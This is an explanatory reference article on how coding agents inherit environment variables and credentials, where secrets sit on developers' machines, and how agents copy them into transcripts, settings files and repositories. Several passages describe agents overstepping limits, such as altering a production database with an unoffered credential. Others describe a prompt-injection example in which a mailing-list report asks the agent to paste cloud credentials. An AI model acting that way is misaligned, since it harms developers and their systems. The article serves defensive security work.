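# Secret Exposure to Coding Agents and Environment-Variable Scrubbing

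## How coding agents run commands and receive configuration

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, running commands and acting on the results. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into file edits and shell commands on a machine. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are both harnesses. A developer typically starts one in a terminal, inside a project's folder, and its commands run with that developer's access. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

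That access nearly always includes credentials, such as API keys, tokens, passwords and private keys, which open a system to whoever holds them. Developers keep many of them in environment variables, which are named text values that a process carries and normally copies to each process it starts. So a coding agent can often read or use credentials unrelated to its task. One defense is scrubbing, which removes sensitive variables from the environment that a command receives. How much it helps depends on how the operating system passes variables between processes and on the loop between the harness and the model.

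### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model provider's API. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. Claude also "doesn't run commands itself", according to Anthropic's *Bash tool*; the surrounding application runs them and returns the output.

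Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives an example in which a user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first turn, Claude runs the test suite, and the output shows three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, which now pass. The fourth turn is a short closing message. All the test output and file contents go back to the provider as input for the next step.

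A model's context is the text available to it at a given step, and this text accumulates during a session. Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, so every new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. If a command prints a password, every later request contains it until the harness compacts the conversation, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Even compaction may not remove the password, because Claude Code's summaries keep key code snippets, which could easily include a database address.

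A password printed in the terminal can remain stored long after the session ends, because copies also exist outside the context. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a plaintext file in the user's home directory and, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, keeps it for 30 days by default. As of May 2026, Anthropic's servers also kept business customers' data for 30 days as standard, with a zero-retention option for some, and kept data for five years for consumers who allowed its use for model improvement.

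### How a command gets its environment

On Linux, the environment is a list of name=value strings. A child process inherits a copy of its parent's list, and when the child starts a new program, the execve system call passes that program its list (Linux man-pages, *environ(7)*). Nothing in this mechanism marks a variable as secret, so a password is passed in the same way as a time zone.

Because the child has only a copy, its changes never reach the parent. If a command deletes a token from its own environment, the harness still has the token and passes it to the next command. A program that starts another can also pass a shortened list instead of its own, and all scrubbing depends on this. Whatever a shell command receives is passed on to the test runner it starts and to anything the test runner starts. Bernstein, a program that launches and coordinates coding agents, relies on this inheritance.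 Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation* describes a design in which Bernstein filters the list once, for a worker process, and the agent that the worker starts inherits the filtered list.

With most coding agents, the terminal's shell starts the harness, which in turn starts other processes, called subprocesses. The shell picks up variables from system-wide files, the user's start-up scripts and export commands the user types. The harness inherits these variables at launch and, by default, passes them on to its subprocesses. In *RFC-AI-0002*, a proposal for safer agent set-ups at Apache Software Foundation projects, Potiuk (2026) writes that default installations give the agent and every shell subprocess full access to the parent shell's variables and the home directory.

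Claude Code also reads variables from a block named env in its settings files. It writes each entry into its own process environment, replacing any value from the shell, and subprocesses inherit the result. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, one of these is a project file that goes into source control, so a key placed there would reach everyone with a copy of the repository. A running session applies a new value as soon as the developer saves the file, but keeps a deleted variable until the next launch.

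Harnesses differ in what persists from one command to the next. Anthropic explains that Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, so a variable exported by one command is gone in the next unless the developer sets up a file to carry it over. With the Bash tool that Anthropic offers to people building their own agents, the application keeps one shell alive across tool calls, and its variables persist. A database password that a command loads from a file therefore remains available to later commands in that shell, whereas in Claude Code it disappears when the command ends.

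### A shell with ten variables

For example, a developer working on a web application with a PostgreSQL database might start a harness from a shell that has these ten variables set.

| Variable | What it does | Grants access? |
|---|---|---|
| PATH | Lists the folders in which the shell looks for programs | No |
| HOME | Gives the location of the user's home directory | No |
| ANTHROPIC_API_KEY | Authenticates requests to Anthropic's models, and bills them | Yes |
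| GITHUB_TOKEN | Lets scripts and tools act on GitHub with the token's permissions | Yes |
| AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID | Identifies a key pair for Amazon's cloud | Yes, with the next one |
| AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY | Is the secret half of that pair | Yes |
| DATABASE_URL | Gives the application's database address, commonly with user name and password inside it | Yes |
| PGPASSWORD | Supplies a password to PostgreSQL's command-line programs | Yes |
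| SSH_AUTH_SOCK | Points to a socket through which programs can use the developer's SSH keys | Yes |
| TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM | Switches parallel processing on or off in a text-processing library | No |

Seven of the ten variables grant access to five kinds of system: the model provider, GitHub, Amazon's cloud, the database and any server that accepts the developer's SSH keys. AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID is useless alone. SSH_AUTH_SOCK contains only a file path, not a secret, but a process that can reach the socket can use the key-holding program behind it to log in as the developer. A command running on the same machine can therefore exploit the value, but a thief on another machine could not.

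The three harmless variables also make scrubbing harder. Without PATH, a shell can't find git by name, so clearing the whole environment breaks ordinary work. HOME contains no secret, but it gives the path to the folder where many credential files are stored. TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM has the word "token" in its name, so a filter that sorts variables by name can wrongly flag it as a secret.

### Harness, subprocess and context

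A secret can be in the harness's own process, in a subprocess or in the model's context, and a secret in one of these is not necessarily in the others.

The harness needs ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, but the model and the commands the harness starts do not. Claude Code sends the key to the provider in a header with each model request, and Codex authenticates in a similar way. Bolin's account shows that the server builds the prompt from the body of the request, so a key in the header never enters the model's context. Anthropic also documents a setting that strips credentials from the environments of subprocesses without removing the key from the harness. The key does not have to be stored in an environment variable at all, since Claude Code can keep API keys in the macOS Keychain, the system's password store.

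An agent can use GITHUB_TOKEN without the token's value entering the context. For example, GitHub's command-line tool, gh, can read the token, authenticate, open a pull request and print only the pull request's address. Potiuk's configuration relies on this separation. It lets gh read its own credential file but forbids Claude Code's Read tool to open that file. Potiuk concludes that the agent can never read the file, which seems too strong, because any subprocess with permission to read the file could also print it, and printed output enters the context. Even where the separation holds, it does not limit what gh does with the token.

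A secret can also reach the context without a subprocess. Claude Code's Read tool opens files from within the harness, so if it opens a configuration file containing passwords, they enter the prompt without ever being loaded as environment variables, and scrubbing doesn't remove them.

At the start of a session, the context usually contains no secrets. Codex's first prompt describes the local environment only by its working directory and the name of the user's shell, with none of the ten variables. One command that lists the environment adds them to the context. Truncation won't prevent this, because Claude Code reads back up to 30,000 characters of a command's output by default, far more than ten variables normally take up.

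An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, often with credentials of its own. The harness typically starts a local MCP server as a subprocess. Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files, processes and network they can reach. According to Anthropic, local MCP servers run outside this sandbox with the user's full access. Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool and relies on MCP servers to enforce their own limits.

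### Why secrets are in variables and .env files

Developers keep configuration in environment variables so that the same program can run on a laptop, on a test server and in production, each with its own database and keys, without changes to the code. This also keeps passwords out of the source files and therefore out of the repository's history. Practically every programming language can read environment variables.

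A .env file is a plain-text file of NAME=value lines in the project folder, from which a program loads its environment variables when it starts. By convention, developers tell git to ignore the file and commit a template with the values left blank. This protects the secrets from people who see the repository, but not from a program that reads the folder on disk. The security company Formal warns in *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* that ignoring .env files in git is no longer sufficient, because leaving one in a folder where Claude Code runs gives Claude Code access to the secrets in it.

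Criticism of the practice is much older than coding agents. Inheritance hands every secret to every child process, whether or not the child has any use for it. Crash reports and debugging pages often include the full environment, because it helps engineers find the fault, and some programs log their settings at start-up. Builds are another route: a program that reads its variables while it is being compiled can carry the build machine's values into the finished product. The third-party library behind ClaudeAgentSDK's *Environment Variables & Secrets* reads variables only at run time for this reason. (The Linux manual's own security warning concerns the opposite danger, a hostile value in a variable such as LD_LIBRARY_PATH that changes how a program behaves.)

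Bernstein's documentation lists the places where an agent can expose secrets. Older critics would have listed some of them too, namely spawned processes, log lines, error messages and stack traces. The documentation adds the prompt, tool output and outgoing requests from the tools the agent calls. These additions make the old weaknesses worse. A stack trace containing a database password used to sit in a log until somebody looked, but an agent's harness routinely sends it to the model provider within seconds and saves it in a transcript.

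### Three causes of harm

A secret can enter the model's context by accident. In the auth.ts example, the test runner inherits DATABASE_URL. If it fails to connect and prints the full address in its error message, the password enters the context, although neither the user nor the model asked for it. In Potiuk's example, the agent takes slightly more initiative. A user asks for help setting up GitHub authentication, and the agent reads a file of stored logins "to save you a step", which brings the contents into the context.

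An agent can also use a credential that nobody offered it. For example, if a test fails because a database column is missing, the agent could add the column to whichever database DATABASE_URL points to. If that is the production database, the agent has changed it even though the password never left the machine. Hiding secrets from the output would not have prevented this. There are recorded incidents both of secrets being copied and of credentials being used without being offered.

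The third cause is an attacker. Anthropic defines prompt injection as a technique in which an attacker tries to override or manipulate an AI assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. For a coding agent, that text can be in anything it reads, such as a README file, a bug report, a web page or the output of a command. The loop makes this possible because it puts all such material in the same prompt as the user's request, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions it should follow. Potiuk's example is an incoming mailing-list report that asks the reader to paste in the contents of an Amazon credentials file "for context". The sender doesn't need an account on the developer's machine because the agent already has the developer's access.

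Potiuk counts inherited variables as a separate failure mode, but they may be better understood as making all three causes worse. A token that a developer put in a shell start-up file years ago for another purpose is present in the environment of every command the agent runs, even if the developer has forgotten it.

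## The credentials within an agent's reach

A command can find many credentials on a developer's computer, such as a forgotten token in a shell start-up file. Cloud tools, SSH, package managers and MCP servers also keep credentials in files, mostly at the same paths on every machine. StepSecurity's *Credentials*, which documents a scanner for company laptops, describes malicious packages that search a list of these known locations and send off whatever they find. A coding agent's commands run with the same access as such a package, so they can reach these files without breaking into anything.

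A credential is within an agent's reach by default if a command the agent runs can read or use it without the developer granting anything beyond the ordinary installation. Many harnesses ask for approval before running a command, but once the developer approves, the operating system treats the command like one the developer typed. The table applies this definition to a laptop without a sandbox.

| Location | What it commonly unlocks | How an agent reaches it by default |
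|---|---|---|
| Shell variables | Model provider, GitHub, cloud account, database | Every command inherits them |
| Project .env file | The application's database and outside services | Commands and the harness's file-reading tool can open it |
| Shell history | Anything the developer once typed into a command | Commands can open it |
| Cloud credential files, such as ~/.aws/credentials | The cloud account, with the key's permissions | Commands can open them, and cloud tools use them automatically |
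| SSH keys in ~/.ssh | Servers and code hosting | Commands can open them, and ssh and git use them automatically |
| GitHub CLI login | Every repository the login covers | gh uses it automatically |
| Package and container logins, such as ~/.npmrc | Private packages, and often the right to publish | Commands can open them, and package tools use them automatically |
| MCP configuration | The service behind each MCP server | Commands can open it, and the agent can call the server's tools |
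| Agent instruction files | Whatever somebody pasted in | The harness loads them into the context |

### Variables, .env files and shell history

A variable that a developer exports in .zshrc exists both in the environment of every process and as text in the file. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, lists such start-up files alongside .env files in its inventory of a developer's laptop. Developers copy .env files from project to project and rarely replace the values, so a production password can end up in the folder of an application that only needs a test database, where an agent can read it whatever its task.

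Shell history is easy to overlook because it feels temporary. Bash and zsh save typed commands to plaintext files, along with any key the developer pasted into a one-off request. Neither shell detects secrets or deletes them after a set time.

### Credential files in the home directory

The command-line tools for the big cloud providers write credentials to disk when a developer logs in. Amazon's tool uses ~/.aws/credentials, Google's uses ~/.config/gcloud and Microsoft's uses ~/.azure. Some of these files contain session tokens that soon expire, but GitGuardian finds static keys with no expiry just as often, and considers these files typically the most valuable target on the machine. In the ten-variable example, the developer's Amazon key pair could easily be in both the environment and ~/.aws/credentials.

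SSH keys can last even longer, because developers generate them once and use them for years, often without a passphrase. The keys give access to servers and code-hosting accounts, and misuse is hard to notice because it looks like the developer logging in. The GitHub CLI, gh, keeps its login in the operating system's password store or in a file under the home directory, and a command that calls gh can use the login in either case.

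A token that can publish to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets its holder release a malicious version of a package that thousands of people install. Docker, which packages applications into images, saves registry credentials when a developer logs in, and few developers delete them afterward.

Nearly all of these credentials are bearer secrets, which work for whoever holds them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) argues that agents inherit an SSH key, a GitHub token, a cloud profile and an npm token simply because these are in the developer's environment. It adds that the services accepting these credentials cannot tell an agent's actions from the developer's. If an agent deletes a storage bucket with the developer's key, the deletion is recorded under the developer's name in Amazon's log.

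### MCP configuration and instruction files

An MCP server needs a credential for the service it connects to, and many developers put it in the configuration file that the harness uses to start the server. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab, which took credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables. Claude Code keeps the configuration either in .mcp.json, a project file that a team can commit, or in ~/.claude.json. An agent can use the credential without opening either file, because the server authenticates when the agent calls its tools.

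CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md are instruction files, in which developers tell an agent about a project's conventions. The harness loads them when a session starts. Unlike a key in a .env file, which stays out of the context until something reads it, a key in an instruction file goes to the model provider with the first request, before the agent has run any commands.

### Laptop, cloud session and production server

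What an agent can reach depends more on where it runs than on which agent it is. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Li, Wu and colleagues point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the local user's full privileges under Claude Code, although Claude Code now offers isolation modes too.

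The laptop has the widest variety of credentials, because one person's work and personal accounts and current and abandoned projects share a home directory. A hosted session starts with far fewer. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, each session gets a fresh virtual machine and a clone of the repository. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the session includes committed files, such as .mcp.json and CLAUDE.md. The developer's SSH keys, AWS credentials file and ~/.claude.json remain on the laptop.

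Developers can add environment variables for these sessions in a settings dialog. Each session copies the values when it starts and sets them as normal environment variables, so every command Claude runs can read them. Anthropic tells users not to put API keys or other credentials there, because cloud environments have no dedicated secrets store and anyone who uses an environment can read its values. The documentation's example includes a DATABASE_URL, but it points to a local database and contains no password. Anyone who uses the environment can also read its setup scripts, which are part of the same configuration and install software before the session begins.

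The risk depends partly on who shares the environment. Administrators can create an environment for a whole organization, and a key in it reaches every member's sessions. A personal environment belongs to one account, so other people are less of a concern, but the agent and every program it starts still receive the key. Edits apply only to new sessions, so running sessions keep a leaked key even after a developer deletes it from the dialog. Only revoking the key at the service that issued it takes effect at once.

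GitHub access is the exception. If the developer sets no token and Anthropic's GitHub proxy handles authentication, GITHUB_TOKEN contains only a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real credential in outgoing requests. The proxy also limits API requests to repositories attached to the session and accepts pushes only to the current working branch. A developer who sets GITHUB_TOKEN by hand loses the placeholder's protection, because the real token passes into the machine unchanged. The documentation allows this when a session needs a command the built-in tools lack, and recommends a narrowly scoped token.

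Under the rule about committed files, a developer with an MCP server set up on their laptop must commit its configuration to use it in the cloud. If that file contains the key, the key enters the repository's history. Moving to a hosted session would then put dozens of credentials in the home directory out of the agent's reach but expose one of them to everyone who can read the repository.

A production server, which runs an application for its real users, usually has fewer credentials than a laptop but more dangerous ones. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand et al., 2026) sorts agents into levels by how much they may do without permission. When a person supervises the session and approves risky steps, the agent's reach covers the developer's machine, build servers and connected services. When the person reviews only the finished result, it extends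 to shared infrastructure and production. The levels describe how people use an agent, so the same product can be at either one.

On such a server, the agent inherits environment variables from the process that starts it. If that process is the application's own service, the variables include the address and password of the live database. If an engineer logs in and starts a harness to investigate a fault, the harness inherits the login shell's variables, but its commands can still read the application's configuration if the engineer's account has permission. Cloud servers can also obtain credentials from the platform through a machine identity, without using a variable or file.

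Credentials close to production are also more likely to work. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) examined GitLab code servers and Docker registries that companies had accidentally left open to the internet. In the Docker images, which are ready to run, 60% of cloud credentials were valid, compared with 47% in the GitLab repositories. For data storage credentials, the figures were 32% and 4%. The absolute numbers may not apply to better-secured systems, but the direction makes sense because an application in production needs a working password, while an old repository can contain an invalid one for years.

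### Counts from public repositories

The same report has the largest count of leaked credentials, 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian scanned 1.94 billion commits, using fixed patterns for keys with a recognizable format and machine learning for passwords and other secrets without one. Its filter for likely false positives deliberately discards some doubtful cases. GitGuardian also excluded repositories with abnormal leak rates and reprocessed its data back to 2021 to make the years comparable.

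The number of secrets rose by 34%, but the number of public commits rose by about 43%, so secrets per commit fell slightly. The rise is mostly due to people publishing much more code, with a lot of help from AI.

GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for humans. These figures don't quite agree, since the yearly average of 3.2% is higher than the August peak of 3.1%, but both series put the rate for the year at about twice the baseline. The co-author line doesn't show whether Claude Code or a person typed the secret.

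In MCP configuration files, GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets, of which 2,117, or 8.8%, worked when it tested them. Some of the others had certainly expired, but GitGuardian can't test many kinds of credential, so 2,117 is a minimum. The web edition, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), breaks down the valid ones. Google API keys made up 19.2%, and PostgreSQL connection strings, which can give a thief access to production data, made up 14%. Next came keys for three web-search and scraping services, which a thief can use to run up a bill.

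Developers often learned to hardcode credentials by following setup instructions. GitGuardian notes that quickstart guides for popular MCP servers show API keys as command-line arguments or inside the JSON configuration file, and that Postgres examples include a complete address with user name and password.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), written for the security company Astrix, estimates how many MCP servers need credentials. Skverer collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to identify what credentials each server uses from its README file, the introductory page of a project. The model classified 88% as requiring credentials, 53% as relying on static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% as using OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access that expires or can be withdrawn. Among servers that use API keys, 79% get them from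 environment variables.

The study covers roughly 3,600 MCP servers. It is usually cited as covering 5,205, but about 30% of those repositories turned out not to be MCP servers. The sample favors popular projects because GitHub's search returns only 1,000 results per query and Skverer sorted them by stars. The model read only descriptions, not code. Skverer suspects that the 88% figure is inaccurate, partly because a README can mention credentials that the server doesn't require.

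The 53% figure for static credentials may be too low. In another 26.4% of servers, the model detected credentials but couldn't identify their type, and the three groups add up to the 88%. If those unidentified servers resemble the rest, about 86% of servers with credentials use static ones. Either way, the usual credential is a key that doesn't expire, stored in an environment variable on the same machine as the agent.

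*The New .env*, by the security company Radware, covers instruction files. The researchers collected about 100,000 of these files from some 45,000 public repositories and ran a deliberately broad pattern search, which flagged 24,441. Anthropic's Claude Haiku model then sorted the flagged files into real secrets, weak ones such as test passwords, and false alarms. The researchers checked a sample of 210 of these classifications by hand. About 88% of the secrets the model had confirmed were real, and they found no real secret among 120 files it had dismissed. They then reviewed every positive finding by hand.

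About 100 confirmed secrets remained, or roughly one per 1,000 files, plus about 300 weak ones. Radware's headline figure of 0.7% is for AGENT.md files and includes weak credentials. The rate of confirmed secrets in those files is 0.17%, or about one file in 600. Of the keys that the researchers could safely test, 60% still worked, and some gave access to production databases.

The search covered nine types of file but not CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, the files for Claude Code and Codex, so the rates for the two harnesses this reference mostly discusses are unknown. Radware's findings on how the secrets got there probably apply more widely. Only 10 to 16% of the commits that introduced a secret showed signs of an AI author, and in two-thirds of the affected repositories the key appeared nowhere else in the documentation. Developers seem to paste a working key into the file so that the agent can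 run something, and then forget about it.

### Why these counts miss private machines

All three studies cover only what people published. A developer who tells git to ignore .env, never commits a key and keeps cloud credentials in ~/.aws adds nothing to GitGuardian's count of 28.65 million. These habits lower the count but don't change what an agent on the developer's laptop can reach.

Private repositories are more likely to contain secrets than public ones. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitors, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to its customers, who may not be typical, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GitGuardian also found that 28% of the incidents it recorded in companies were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. An agent with an MCP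 server for one of these tools can search it too.

Credentials also often stay valid for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found in public commits and confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Owners have even less reason to replace a key that never left their laptop than one that was published.

### Measurements of private machines

The best evidence about the credentials on private machines comes from Shai-Hulud 2, a worm that spread through npm packages in November 2025. When somebody installed an infected package, the worm copied the machine's environment variables, often searched local files for secrets, and published the results in public GitHub repositories. It had the same access as an ordinary subprocess, so the data it stole approximates what a coding agent's commands could have read on those machines.

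The worm's own scan had flagged 339,000 unique secrets, but most were false alarms, some of them strings in the worm's own code. GitGuardian rescanned the published files and found 33,185 unique secrets, of which 3,760 still worked. More had probably worked on the day of the theft, since many owners had revoked their keys before GitGuardian tested them. GitHub tokens are overrepresented because the worm needed one to publish anything.

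These came from 6,943 machines. GitGuardian's histogram shows that 44% of them had more than 10 secrets and about 6% had more than 100. (The full report says about 30% had more than 10 secrets, which matches the histogram's figure for more than 20.) GitGuardian classifies 59% of the machines as build servers, and *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, estimates that only 23% of infections were on developer machines. The data therefore describes development environments in general and can't show how many secrets a typical laptop holds.

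The available figure for laptops is less well documented. GitGuardian's *Extending our mission with Developer Endpoint Protection* reports an average of 150 secrets per developer laptop at companies that tested a new scanner before its release. Some machines had thousands, so the median could be far lower. The announcement doesn't give the number of laptops or companies, or the share of secrets that worked, and GitGuardian had a commercial interest in the result because it was launching the scanner. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* reports the same data and cautions against treating it as an estimate for every developer machine. Private keys made up 38% of the unique secrets, and credentials for clouds, identity providers and secret managers made up another 22%.

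GitGuardian also attributes about 40% of secrets to the directories and logs of AI tools, but its accounts differ on which secrets the figure covers. The announcement limits it to high and critical secrets. In the press release, which Security Boulevard published as *GitGuardian adds endpoint protection as developer laptops become credential troves* (2026), the chief executive gives the figure without that limit. Both versions support the idea that agents add to the stock of secrets on a laptop, but neither is precise enough to compare with later measurements.

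The count from an earlier attack was much lower. According to Ganesan, malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines in 2025, or about two per machine, partly by having the AI tools on those machines search for secrets. The gap between 2 and 150 probably comes more from how credentials were counted than from differences between the laptops. A count of stolen credentials includes only those the search found and managed to send, while a scanner sold to security teams counts everything that resembles a credential, including ones that no longer work. Neither number measures what an agent reads during ordinary work.

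The most useful finding for scrubbing may be that each working secret in the Shai-Hulud data appeared in about eight places on average. GitGuardian interprets these as copies on the same machine, in start-up files, build outputs, editor settings and tool caches. Eight may be too high for GitHub tokens, because the worm reused stolen tokens and so duplicated them across its repositories. But even if the true number is three, removing a variable from a command's environment leaves two copies on the disk.

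## How agents come to copy or use secrets

Even without an attacker, coding agents make some of these extra copies themselves, and they can do damage with credentials they never copy. An agent that needs a database password for a single query can leave it in several files by the end of the session, and the developer may not notice any of them.

### The path of one password

Suppose the developer with the PostgreSQL application asks an agent why a page loads slowly on the staging server, a private copy of the live site. The agent reads the project's .env file, which contains the staging password. This puts the password in the agent's context, the session transcript and the next request to the model provider.

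The agent then writes a command to query the database. If it refers to the password by a variable name, the shell fills in the value when the command runs, and the model's text contains no secret. But the agent can also type the password into the command. Claude Code's design probably encourages this, because a variable loaded in one command is not available to the next, while a command that contains the password works every time. Anything that records the agent's commands then also records the password.

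If the query is useful, the agent may save it as a script with the password still in it. The script looks like any other new file in the project, so when the developer asks the agent to commit the day's work, the agent can add the script to the repository's history. A push then copies it to GitHub.

| Where the password is | How it gets there | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Environment of a command | The command inherits it or loads it from .env | Until the process ends |
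| Model's context | A command prints it, or the harness reads the file | Until the session ends or compaction drops it |
| Provider's servers | The harness sends the context with each request | Until the provider's retention period ends |
| Session transcript | The harness saves every command and result | 30 days by default in Claude Code |
| Permission settings | The developer permanently approves a command that contains it | Until somebody deletes it |
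| Script, test or notes | The model writes it into a project file | Until somebody deletes it |
| Local git history | The developer or the agent commits one of these files | Until somebody rewrites the history |
| Public repository or package | Somebody pushes or publishes the project | Indefinitely, since other people may have copies |

A copied password persists once it is in a file that nothing deletes automatically, such as a settings file or a script. Until the developer pushes that file, they can remove the password by cleaning up one machine. After a push to a public repository, the only reliable remedy is to replace the password at the database, which makes every copy useless. Transcripts normally expire, but some people commit them, which makes them last just as long.

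Secrets in notes are easy to overlook. Radware repeatedly found instruction files with a short guide to fixing an "API key invalid" error. The guide marks the placeholder key as the problem and then gives the solution, which is the natural place to paste a working key. Whoever writes such a note is trying to keep the next session from hitting the same error.

### Approved commands that contain passwords

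The largest study of copies that a harness makes covers the permission settings in the table. Claude Code normally asks the developer before it runs a shell command. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it adds a rule to .claude/settings.local.json, a file in the project folder. The rule is sometimes a general pattern but often the exact command, as TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) explains. A password in the command therefore goes into the file as plain text.

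The security company Apiiro searched GitHub's public code for this file from November 1 to 3, 2026, and found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one secret. Larger files were more likely to contain one. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports that Apiiro found secrets in one in ten files over 8 KB and in fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. If each permanent approval adds a line, that would explain the pattern, and the developers who use Claude Code most would also be the most exposed.

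Press reports disagree on the total because some confuse files with secrets. The breakdown in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) resolves the discrepancy. Apiiro found 1,379 secrets in the 1,122 files and another 1,160 elsewhere, for a total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Of those 1,160, 734 were only in older versions of the same file, and the rest were in places such as the shared settings.json file and saved agent transcripts. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports the 1,160 correctly but describes the 1,122 files as 1,122 secrets.

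Apiiro did not try any of the credentials. It counted 636 values as secrets because they matched a provider's key format, and 743 because they were passwords or tokens for publicly reachable hosts. The host requirement should exclude most throwaway passwords for databases on a developer's own laptop, but a password that meets it may no longer work. One company Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting a large number, although its criteria look fairly strict.

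More than a third of the 1,379 secrets give direct access to a database. They include 379 database passwords and 122 service keys for Supabase, a database host. IT Post also lists 23 Amazon keys, 42 tokens for npm or code-hosting sites, and 43 SSH logins for servers reachable from the internet. Database passwords are the most common, probably because common database tools accept a password as part of the command. The owners of the affected repositories include 63 organizations. Two of the most serious finds were a database vendor's administrator key for its own cloud and the owner password of a medical-records database.

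### How the settings file reached GitHub

To keep the file out of repositories, Claude Code adds the file's name to the developer's global ignore list when it first writes the file inside a git repository. That list applies to every repository on the developer's computer. Claude Code doesn't add the name to the project's own .gitignore file, so a colleague who clones the project may not have the entry. The entry may also be missing if the folder became a repository only after Claude Code wrote the file. Ignore rules have no effect on a file that git already tracks, so if somebody has committed the file once, each new approval shows up as an ordinary change.

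In half of the affected repositories, the file with the secret had been there for at least 217 days, and in 118 repositories it had been there for more than a year. Apiiro also found the same secrets in 211 forks of 74 repositories, and the original owners can't delete them from the forks.

Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News on November 7, and Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes him at length. Cherny wrote that Claude Code had historically not scrubbed secrets and that the team was looking into prevention. He also argued that developers shouldn't check this file into source control, and that because Claude Code ignores it automatically, people must have created and committed these copies by hand.

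Apiiro's data makes that last argument hard to accept as a full explanation. Of the 1,105 repositories whose history Apiiro traced, 539 had a commit that changed the file and listed Claude as a co-author. Apiiro concludes that Claude often commits the file itself. But the co-author line doesn't show who decided to include the file, since a developer who asks Claude to commit everything gets the same line. Both accounts could be true of the same repository if a person commits the file once and the agent's later commits keep publishing whatever the developer has approved since. KIberblick adds that Claude Code's commit instructions warn the model about .env and credentials.json but not about Claude Code's own settings file.

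Cherny also recommended scanning repositories for secrets, but this would only partly help. Apiiro ran two widely used scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, but only about 300 files were flagged by both, and 215 were missed by both. Scanners do well with keys that have a recognizable prefix and a long random part. They have more trouble with a password that a person chose, in the middle of a database command, because it looks like an ordinary word.

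Cherny also recommended auto mode, in which a classifier approves most commands and the developer has fewer rules to save. A reader pointed out that auto mode still sometimes asks about a sensitive command, and that the developer's answer can create the same kind of rule. Cherny called this a "good catch". The team planned to prototype a fix in auto mode and a basic secret scan. As of November 8, Anthropic had given no release date for either. Users had reported the behavior as early as August 11, 2025, and a bot closed that report the following January after 60 days without activity.

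The fault is in the harness. Apiiro reproduced the leak with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and of the 16 coding agents it compared, only Claude Code wrote the full approved command to a project file by default. A better model would therefore not necessarily fix the problem, but storing approvals differently could. One workaround is to approve a pattern, such as every command that starts with "npm run", so that the file never contains the arguments. This leaks fewer passwords but gives the agent more freedom, because npm run executes whatever scripts the project defines, and an agent that can edit the project can change those scripts. Anthropic considers such rules so permissive that auto mode drops them.

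If a developer's file is already public, Apiiro recommends replacing every credential the file has ever contained before cleaning up the repository. The order matters because the cleanup doesn't remove the credentials from forks and clones, and it can make the problem seem solved.

### Packages and screenshots

The same file had appeared in public before. The security company ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) warned in February that the folders of AI coding tools were accumulating secrets and that developers were pushing them to GitHub. The AI security company Lakera then followed up an observation by Kirill Efimov and looked for the file in npm packages. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), Lakera examined roughly 46,500 packages and found the settings file in 428. Thirty-three of those files, from 30 packages,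 contained live credentials.

That is about one file in 13, compared with about one in 90 in Apiiro's study. Lakera's sample is small, and people who publish packages may use the tool more heavily. The global ignore list also doesn't keep files out of published packages, because npm uses the ignore files inside the project, not the developer's global git settings. A file that git ignores can therefore still ship to everyone who installs the package.

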